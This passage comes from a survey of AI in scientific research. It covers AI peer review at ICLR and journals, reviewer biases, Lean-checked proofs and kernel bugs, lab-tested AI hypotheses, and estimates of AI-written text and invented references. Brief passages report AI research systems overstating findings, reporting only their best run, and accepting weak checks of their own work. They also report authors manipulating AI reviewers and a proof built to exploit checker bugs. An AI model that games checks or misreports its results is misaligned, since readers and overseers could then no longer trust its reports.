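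That control does not cover a reviewer who reads the paper, forms an opinion and has a model write it up from notes. The 21% therefore estimates how many reviews had AI-written text, and the share with AI-made judgments could be lower. Emi argues that reviewers also let AI judge the papers, because scores rose with the amount of AI in the review. The rise fits his explanation, but it may also be that reviewers who take less care are more generous.

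*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human review scores on 8,015 papers that had received both kinds of review, using Pangram's labels to tell them apart. The average human score predicted the conference's decision better than the average AI score, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.71. Part of this gap may come from the number of reviews, because most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging several reviews gives a steadier score than a single review.

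ICLR responded that reviewers must disclose their use of a model and take responsibility for what it writes. Its organizers used detectors only to select reviews for a person to check, and warned that anyone who had posted false claims or invented references could have their own submissions rejected. Bans on using models are hard to enforce. Lu, Luo and Yu cite a randomized comparison at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), in which 22.5% of the reviewers who were banned from using a model reported using one anyway. Readers can therefore no longer assume that an acceptance at a large machine-learning conference reflects only human judgment.

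### The best case for AI reviewers

Scores and surveys are weak evidence of whether each criticism in a review is right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists rated papers in their own fields and spent 469 hours on the work. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

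| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that met all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human reviewer of each paper on the combined measure, and the difference was statistically significant. The other two models roughly tied with the best human. All three models were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more important. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had raised, and most of these were correct. This is a stronger result than agreement with a conference's decisions, because specialists checked the substance of the criticisms.

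The scoring favored short reviews. Kim and colleagues limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms per paper, while people wrote as many as they liked, including small corrections that could not count as important. The best human reviews had about twice as many criticisms meeting all three tests as GPT-5.2's reviews. The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI, and when two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed on its importance only 60% of the time. They judged GPT-5.2's review to be at least as good overall as the best human review for 49% of the papers.

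The journals eventually accepted all 82 papers. The study therefore shows that AI reviewers can help improve a sound paper, but it did not test whether they would keep a bad one from being published.

Kim and colleagues conclude that AI should add to human reviews, not replace them, partly because AI reviews overlap more than human reviews do. When they paired criticisms from two AI reviewers of the same paper, 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same thing, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern in scores for 60 ICLR papers, where AI scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI reviewers at Agents4Science agreed with each other about as much. Averaging several AI reviews, as the Automated Reviewer does with five, reduces random variation but not any blind spots that the reviews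 share.

### Biases

In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for biases in two language models by changing one thing at a time in ICLR 2025 submissions and comparing the models' scores. The models favored papers from prestigious institutions over papers from unknown ones and marked down cautious wording. They also tended to accept authors' rebuttals that were confident but offered no evidence.

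Human reviewers also favor famous authors. Lu, Luo and Yu describe an experiment with a finance manuscript in which 65% of reviewers recommended rejection when they saw only an unknown author's name, compared with 23% when they saw only a Nobel laureate's. Hiding the names, as double-blind conferences do, deals with this bias in people and largely deals with it in models.

No comparable measure hides a paper's tone. A bias toward confident claims is a particular concern for automated research because the systems already tend to overstate their findings. An AI reviewer with this bias will give a lower score to an agent that reports its doubts. If developers choose or train systems by those scores, they will get more confident papers whether or not the evidence has improved. Baumann et al. and Wang et al. also found that authors can manipulate AI reviewers into giving higher scores without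 improving the research.

### What an AI reviewer can check

AI reviewers are most useful when the evidence for a fault is in the paper itself. They can compare a number in the text with the same number in a table, redo a calculation, follow a proof, or notice that a conclusion contradicts an earlier section. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes judging AI reviewers by how well they find such contradictions rather than by how closely their reviews resemble human ones. With a search tool, a reviewer can also check whether each reference exists. Confirming that a reference supports the claim it is cited for takes more work, because the reviewer has to read the source.

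Some venues already limit AI to tasks of this kind. According to Lu, Luo and Yu, the economics journal *Econometrica* runs conditionally accepted papers through a tool that looks for technical errors and unclear writing, and leaves referees to judge each paper's contribution. Authors can use the same checks before anyone else sees the paper. ICML offered them AI feedback before its 2026 review, as did STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) reports that 35% of theory-paper authors in these trials found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. The figure is self-reported, but authors had little reason to invent faults in their own proofs.

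Checking a manuscript alone cannot confirm that the experiments took place as described, and the AAAI system, despite its multiple stages, had only the PDF. Kim and colleagues also gave their AI reviewers the code for the 74% of papers where it was available. One AI reviewer found that the code for a chemistry simulation passed a matrix to a standard solver without checking it first, and showed with a small test that the program could crash.

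An automated research system that tries 20 variants and reports only the best can still produce a paper with consistent tables, real references and correct arithmetic. Having both logs and code greatly helped the AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested, but code alone may not reveal the abandoned runs.

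## Results confirmed by proof checkers and laboratory experiments

A valid mathematical proof establishes its theorem even if the system failed 999 times before finding it, so readers don't need the logs of the failures. A laboratory experiment run by people outside the system can provide some of the same assurance. In such cases, scientists can accept a result without trusting the system that proposed it or the paper that describes it.

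### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker is a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language. The mathematical results in this section all use a checker called Lean. Its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

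The kernel certifies that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to judge whether that statement means what the paper says it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any "natural number", but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The resulting statement is false and so has no proof, though Lean accepts it as well-formed. A statement that is accidentally easier to prove than the intended one is more dangerous, because it may well have a valid proof.

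An expert can usually check a short statement by reading it, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized research, carries a notice that people still need to verify that the formal statements match the original ones.

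When a paper is described as "checked in Lean", less of it can have been checked than readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. By Xena's count, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything. Three of the papers have been retracted so far, all because of a sign error, and none had Lean code.

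### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean and nanoda, a separately written checker, both accepted the disproof. The proof was worthless because it relied on a bug that let Lean accept a contradiction.

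Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the two checkers had unrelated faults and that the false proof was designed to pass both. His team released a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. Lawrence Paulson (2026) writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knows of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. The Collatz case supports his point less than it seems to, because the disproof passed only a week-old version of nanoda, whose developers had already fixed its bug. Anyone who relies on a second checker needs to keep it up to date.

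Lean now comes with four additional checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude models wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, so the assurance is partly circular, and a compiler bug could still cause errors. To reduce that risk, the developers also wrote a version in another programming language. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. When several current checkers agree, an error is now more likely to come from a mistake in the formal statement than from a bug in the kernel.

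### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents, running on a non-public model and directed by the company's mathematicians, had found a blowup. The proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, as the prize problem does. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the check by Lean, a program that verifies proofs, gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

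OpenAI also published a written proof, but *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof does not correspond to it. Even if that is right, the theorem is true as long as the formal statement is the intended one. But readers can't assume that Lean has checked the written argument, which could have errors that the formal proof avoids. The paper also shows that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so no automatic translation into Lean can be faithful in every case.

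Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had released proofs of blowup for several related equations, also with a smooth outside force. They had also used AI heavily and checked their arguments in Lean. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that they had to publish much earlier than planned "due to external events". He credited Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with developing the underlying approach.

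OpenAI's announcement set off a debate over who should get credit and how much people and machines had each contributed, as the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede report in *After Math* (2026). The Lean proof can't settle this because it doesn't record where the ideas came from. To assign credit, outsiders would need logs showing what the people and agents had each worked out, from what material and when, even though those logs have no bearing on whether the theorem is true.

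A proof checker also does not assess whether a theorem matters. Five days before the announcement, Tao (2026) pointed out that an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem would hardly change weather prediction or other applications, because engineers already know how well their simulations work. Much of the problem's value lay in the methods people would develop while solving it. He worried about a mostly AI-generated solution that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". De Toffoli and Duede discuss the broader worry that mathematics could be "solved", as many people say chess has been.

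### Proofs that people have understood

Lean has verified the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, and human readers have followed the argument. The conjecture concerns a polynomial in many variables, each 0 or 1, whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable measures how much the value tends to change when that variable flips. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if the polynomial has degree *d* and its variance is not negligible, then however many variables there are, at least one has an influence of at least 1/poly(*d*), where poly(*d*) is some fixed power of *d*.

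The two researchers cared about the conjecture because it would limit the advantage of quantum computers. If a quantum algorithm reads its input *T* times, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* in the input bits. An ordinary computer can simulate the algorithm by repeatedly reading the most influential bit and substituting its value into the polynomial. Once no influential bit is left, the polynomial is nearly constant, so the computer can give the answer. If the conjecture is true, this takes only polynomially more reads than the quantum algorithm on most inputs. Quantum computers would then have no exponential advantage in the number of reads needed to answer yes-or-no questions about random data.

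In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof in which the influence is at least about 1/*d*⁶. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system found the proof while running a non-public Anthropic model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) admitted that he had not yet understood the proof, but he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and experts had gone through it and understood it. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford had already written their own exposition. Aaronson had blogged about an attempted proof in 2019 that turned out to be wrong.

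Even so, people misread the result. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist. For example, the theorem doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, which relies on a repeating pattern in its input.

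Many other machine-checked proofs have had no such readers. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that this proof had a Lean certificate, but that hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs in the release. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward the conjecture for years, but she found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without help from AI.

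In November, Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which includes the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is enormous and exists only as Lean code. Breitner describes how mathematicians checked it with con-leche, which was then only a few months old. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new results by how well people had "digested" them. A readable proof of blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, came first. A proof of Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force came second; its strategy was clear, but it still needed proper writing up. The Riemann proof came last. Mathematicians can already use it as a theorem, but they can't yet learn much from it about why the hypothesis is true.

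### Anthropic's lattice results

In cryptography, a theorem can be correct without settling whether real systems are secure. Lattice cryptography protects data with hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The US standards agency NIST based two of its newest standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on lattices because a large quantum computer could break older systems. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with proofs in Lean. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for attacking lattices with the kind of algebraic structure that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use.

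Anthropic had sent the results two weeks earlier to several members of an outside panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the attack doesn't break the standards. These lattices are made of blocks of size *n*, and for a fixed number of blocks the running time of the attack grows roughly as

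*n*^(*c* log *n*),

where *c* depends on the number of blocks. This is faster than any fixed power of *n* but much slower than exponential growth, so making the blocks bigger adds less security than cryptographers had believed.

The standards, however, keep *n* at 256 and add more blocks when they need more security. The panel found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the standards. The formula greatly understates this, giving only 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, operations for *n* = 256 and *c* = 1 (using logarithms to base 2). Earlier attacks need vastly less computation than the new one and are already infeasible. CIRG recommended continuing the move to the new standards, although it expects improvements to the attack. Keegan Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that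 the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

That judgment depends on particular key sizes and the cost of running a quantum computer, so Lean could not have supplied it. In Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the computer scientist Richard DeMillo adds that a correct formal proof does not establish every claim in the published papers. He also complains about news coverage that said the work cracked advanced encryption. Otto (2026) was more careful, writing in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the work only slightly weakened the mathematics behind the standards.

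Anthropic also said it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. But no proof checker can certify that a search was thorough, so the value of this evidence depends on how hard Anthropic tried. The panel therefore asked AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems withstood attack, and how much effort they put into each.

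Outsiders have even less evidence about another set of findings. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in other cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the details to the US government but did not publish them. There may be good reasons for that, but the public has to trust the companies and the government about how serious the weaknesses are.

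### Findings tested in the laboratory

In biology, the AI system usually proposes an explanation or a treatment, and people test it. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist uses a group of agents to propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. The company's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes two of the system's successes. One involved José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance, and found that some acquire tails from viruses, which let them enter new host species. Before publishing this, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Two days later it returned five possible explanations, with his team's answer ranked first.

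Google told Penadés that the system had not seen his unpublished work. The experimental evidence came entirely from his team, so the finding doesn't depend on trusting Co-Scientist. It is harder to say how much the system would have contributed if nobody had known the answer. Someone who knows the answer may hint at it when describing the problem, and the team's earlier publications may have contained clues. Google's account suggests the idea would have saved the team years, but they would still have had to test it and perhaps some of the other four ideas.

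The other case was a real prediction. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two candidates and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and promoted the regeneration of liver cells. The tests are good evidence of what those two drugs do in cells, but not of whether they would help patients. They are weak evidence that the system chooses better than Peltz. If two of the five drugs work and the five were divided between the lists at random, both would be on Co-Scientist's list 30% of the time.

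Anthropic's announcement of September 23, 2026, was more contentious. The company had set up a molecular biology laboratory in which agents read the literature and form hypotheses for human scientists to test. It reported a first discovery from 950 agents that had worked for 21 hours. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) explains that the agents had found a pattern of repeated DNA around a known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had described the pattern before and compared it to the one that led to the gene-editing technology CRISPR.

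Some biologists were angry. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed a widely shared post in which one biologist wrote that finding clusters of odd genes and repeats is often the easy part. Critics also pointed to earlier research and accused Anthropic of exaggeration. Anyone with the DNA sequences can confirm that the pattern exists, but it takes laboratory work to learn what the enzyme does and whether people can use it. MIT Technology Review also reports a more general objection, that AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than tools like microscopes, although new knowledge usually comes from many people building on each other's work and instruments. Narrowing down millions of sequences is useful whether the system is called a discoverer or a tool.

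In a physics experiment at the Institute of Science Tokyo, agents did much more of the work. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026) connected agents to equipment that uses microwave pulses to control the spins of tiny defects in a diamond. People built the apparatus and set its safety limits. The agents chose the question, derived a theory, wrote the control software and took the measurements. The agent acting as principal investigator rejected 75 proposed questions over about 30 hours.

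The accepted question was how many calibration measurements are needed to predict the spins' response to any sequence of up to *L* pulses. The original proposal showed that 8*L*² + 6*L* + 1 were enough. The agent derived an exact minimum of *L*² + 1, which reduces the number for three pulses from 91 to 10. To test this, the agents made ten calibration measurements and fixed their predictions for four other sequences before analyzing the results for those four.

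The first run met all ten accuracy criteria that the agents had set in advance, but some control measurements that should have matched did not. The signal had drifted during the morning and jumped at 11:48, when someone switched on the lights. The agents declared the run inconclusive and changed the measurement procedure without relaxing the criteria. A new six-hour run passed every check. The main quantity was 40.0 ± 0.4 in the experiment's units, compared with a prediction of 39.7 ± 1.3. Simpler methods predicted zero.

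The decision to reject an apparently successful run is encouraging, because many agents in the audits of computational papers accepted weak checks of their own work. But this is one study, reported by the system's developers, and the same group of agents made the prediction and judged the outcome. Repeating the measurement in another laboratory could make the confirmation much stronger.

### The cost of checking by field

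Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Extending that comparison gives a rough order of fields:

| Kind of result | What a check requires | What a successful check can leave open |
|---|---|---|
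| Formal proof | Computing time and an expert reading of the statement | Whether the theorem matters |
| Runnable code | Rerunning the program, preferably on fresh data | Whether the task represents the real problem |
| Laboratory work | Hours to months, with materials, equipment and skilled staff | Whether the effect occurs outside the laboratory |
| Clinical and social research | Often years, with many participants | Whether the effect holds for other people and places |

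The order has exceptions. Con-leche can check Lean's entire main library in about 100 seconds, but Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines. The Xena post reports that its writer could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A large machine-learning experiment can cost more to repeat than a simple test on cells. People may also skip inexpensive checks, and most of the papers that failed audits described work that ran entirely on computers.

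These differences matter more as ideas are generated faster. Google DeepMind expects the gap between new hypotheses and the capacity to test them to widen in most fields. Automated laboratories could help, but they suit only some kinds of work and can't speed up biological processes such as cell growth. Thang Luong, who led the company's work on a proof-writing system called Aletheia, warns of "proof indigestion" in mathematics, where human attention is becoming the scarce resource.

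### Missing failures

Developers announce the cases that worked. Confirmation of a drug candidate or proof is good evidence for that result, but it gives little indication of how far to trust the same system's next proposal in a field where checking is expensive. Zitnik describes the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". Even in mathematics, most failures are not made public. Aaronson was surprised that OpenAI's October release did not include his conjecture and assumed the company must have tried it, but outsiders don't know which problems its models failed to solve.

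A fixed set of problems gives a better idea of reliability. In February 2026, mathematicians ran the First Proof challenge, using ten research problems they had kept unpublished so that no model could have seen them in training. Aletheia solved six in the week allowed, the best result of any entrant. Biologists could run a similar trial by registering a system's next 50 hypotheses and testing all of them, but they would have to pay for 50 sets of experiments.

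## What the published literature shows about AI text and errors

Audits and expert reviews cover a few hundred papers at a time. To study the literature as a whole, researchers use software to count features of millions of papers, mainly word choices and references.

### Estimating AI text from word frequencies

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, words such as "delve", "intricate" and "pivotal" spread through scientific writing, because language models use them much more often than scientists did. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) compared how often words appeared in 14 million biomedical abstracts with how often earlier years predicted they would, the same method that studies of the Covid pandemic used to estimate excess deaths. In 2024, "delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted.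 The researchers concluded that a language model had processed at least 10% of that year's abstracts. The words that became unusually common in 2024 were almost all stylistic, whereas those that did so during the pandemic were mostly terms for new subject matter, such as "remdesivir".

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1.1 million papers up to September 2024 in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. They measure word frequencies in model-generated text, then estimate what mix of human and AI writing would produce the frequencies found in real papers. Their group's estimates of the AI-written share in early 2024 ranged from 7% for *Nature* and its sister journals to 17% for computer science preprints. The results depend heavily on which model and prompts the researchers use. Two studies that applied this method to the same computer science abstracts estimated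 18% and 35%.

That comparison comes from Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, who avoid generating any AI text. Let *q* be the share of papers containing a certain word, *h* the share that would contain it if nobody used AI, *a* the share of AI-assisted papers that contain it, and *β* the share of papers that are AI-assisted. Then

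*q* = (1 − *β*)*h* + *βa*, so *β* = (*q* − *h*) ÷ (*a* − *h*).

The share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain a given word can't be observed, but assuming it is 100% gives a minimum for the share of all abstracts that were AI-assisted. For example, "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, compared with an expected 33% without AI, so at least (0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 25%, were AI-assisted. The researchers then used a large set of words, so that nearly every assisted paper would contain at least one and the minimum would be close to the true value. By this method, 89% of full biomedical papers from December 2025 showed signs of AI writing or editing.

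A paper counts toward the 89% if a model edited any part of it. In random passages of 255 words, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. The weak point is *h*, which comes from fitting a straight line to the years 2018 to 2022 and extending it. The estimate is too high if people have picked up the new words from reading AI text, and too low if they now avoid those words.

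Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, counted telltale words in 207,111 papers, relative to each paper's length. They used 392 papers whose authors had acknowledged using a model to learn what assisted writing looks like. Their estimate of the share of papers written with assistance in 2025 depended on how they assumed astronomers' own vocabulary would have changed. Of the three assumptions they tried, one gave 54% and another gave as much as 80%. The estimate never fell below 36% in their other checks. The excess of telltale words shrank by more than half between 2023 and 2026, which they attribute to authors learning to avoid them. A method that doesn't allow for this could show a fall in use when authors had only become better at hiding it.

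### Trained detectors and their errors

Pangram, the detector behind the figures on ICLR reviews, is a model trained to classify text using examples of human and AI writing. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) applied Pangram and a word-frequency estimator from Liang's group to titles and abstracts from arXiv. Earlier evaluations had found error rates below 1% for Pangram and below 2.4% for the estimator. They checked both for false alarms on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. Pangram flagged none, but the estimator attributed 1.9% of ordinary research papers and 13.1% of review papers to AI, so Elazar and Antoniak corrected its later figures for this bias.

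| Papers from 2025 | Method | Estimated share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine, full papers | Word frequency | 77% |
| Biomedicine, abstracts | Word frequency | 53% |
| Astronomy, full papers | Word frequency | 54% to 80% |
| Computer science, research papers (titles and abstracts) | Word frequency, corrected | 19% |
| Computer science, research papers (titles and abstracts) | Pangram | 23% |
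| Computer science, review papers (titles and abstracts) | Word frequency, corrected | 28% |
| Computer science, review papers (titles and abstracts) | Pangram | 43% |

These figures can't be used to rank the fields. Computer science has the lowest figure here, but Liang and colleagues found the most AI text in computer science papers when they compared fields by a single method. The biomedical estimate includes light editing, whereas detectors are designed to flag text that a model generated. It is also much harder to measure how many AI-written papers a method misses than how many human-written ones it wrongly flags, because nobody knows for certain how scientists wrote most recent papers.

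These methods detect AI text but can't determine whether AI did the research. They may count a paper by a chemist who spent two years on an experiment and had a model translate the write-up, but will probably miss one by someone who rewrote the output of an automated research system in their own words. Saad and Ting read 513 statements in which astronomers acknowledged using a model, and the stated purpose was almost always grammar, clarity or language editing. Authors who let a model do more may be less willing to admit it.

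### More papers, and polish as a sign of quality

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., *Science*, December 2025) examined how authors' output changes after they start using language models. It covered 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mainly for social science and law). The study dated each author's adoption to their first abstract with signs of AI text, then compared their output before and after with that of similar authors who showed no such signs. After adoption, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN.

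The researchers say they have not shown that AI caused the increase. They can identify an author as an AI user only when that author posts a paper, so the apparent start of AI use will tend to fall in a productive period. Authors with several projects to write up may also be more likely to use a model for help. The study counts preprints, and their number can grow without any increase in discoveries.

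Kusumegi and colleagues also measured the complexity of the writing by the length of its sentences and words. Preprints with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a journal or at a conference if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 followed the same pattern. A likely reason is that sophisticated prose used to take effort and knowledge of the subject, and a model can now produce it for anyone. But the reversal may also partly reflect reviewers marking down papers that sounded like AI. Either way, polished writing is no longer a useful sign of careful research.

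### References to works that do not exist

An invented reference is a more definite fault than a suspicious word, because anyone can check whether the work exists. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers, including workshop papers, accepted at three leading language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. They used software to find references whose titles matched nothing in the main databases, then searched for those works by hand. They found hallucinated references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.3%) and 275 from 2025 (2.6%). At EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences, the share was 3.7%.

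The rise was smaller in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. On average, 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had an invalid reference, compared with 1.61% in 2025. Sixteen people spent about a month checking the 2,530 references that the software flagged, and only 739 were invalid. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed just 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers, but the number at the field's main conference rose from three to 17 in a year.

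Two studies of biomedical papers give very different counts of invented references. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, checked 97 million references in PubMed Central papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, and the share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate that journal papers in the same archive had 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025 alone, about twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found over the whole period they studied.

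Much of the gap probably comes from what each team could detect. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identification number, so they could find an invented work only if its reference carried a false number. Blinded reviewers agreed with 91% of a sample of the system's findings, but the team did not measure how many invented references the system missed. Zhao and colleagues tried to match every academic reference to a database and counted the rise in unmatched ones since ChatGPT appeared. This method catches far more, but it can't prove that a particular reference is fake, and anything else that made references harder to match would inflate the total. The *Lancet* count is best read as a minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' figure as a rougher guide to the real scale.

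Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers in four large collections contained almost 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025. In August 2025, the rate was 1.9% of all references on SSRN and between 0.2% and 0.4% in the other three collections. Authors working alone or in small teams had the highest rates. Most affected papers have only a few hallucinated references, but some have many more. In one surgical paper, 18 of 30 references were invented. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that each of the 18 was tailored to the paper's narrow topic and credited to real urologists.

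Existing checks catch few of these references. In GhostCite's survey, 77% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and estimate that 85% of the hallucinated references remained in them. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers in the *Lancet* audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Automated checks would help, but they also flag innocent authors. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), ICLR used one for its 2026 conference and reported a significant rate of false alarms.

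Even a perfect check of this kind would confirm only that a cited work exists. Zhao and colleagues think papers more often cite a real work for something it doesn't say, and nobody can yet detect that reliably at scale.

### Formulaic, misattributed and fraudulent papers

Some papers have real references and real data but almost no scientific value. In 2025 Matt Spick of the University of Surrey and his colleagues published a study of papers that used NHANES, a large public survey of Americans' health, to link a single factor to a single medical condition. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Such papers are easy to mass-produce because the data are free and the same analysis works for any pair of factor and condition. With 100 factors and 50 conditions there are 5,000 possible pairs, and even if none had a real connection,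 about 250 would pass the usual 5% test of significance by chance. Each of those results could be published without mentioning the other 4,999 tests. The timing suggests that AI contributed to the surge, but a person with a template could write the same papers.

AI also makes it easy to publish under someone else's name. Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, found an article credited to him in an obscure journal he had never written for. He examined the 53 articles in that journal with the fewest in-text citations and judged that at least 48 were AI-generated. Because he picked the most suspicious articles, this is not the rate for the whole journal. Hallucinated references can also name real scientists. Zhao and colleagues found that these scientists have, on average, 69% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references.

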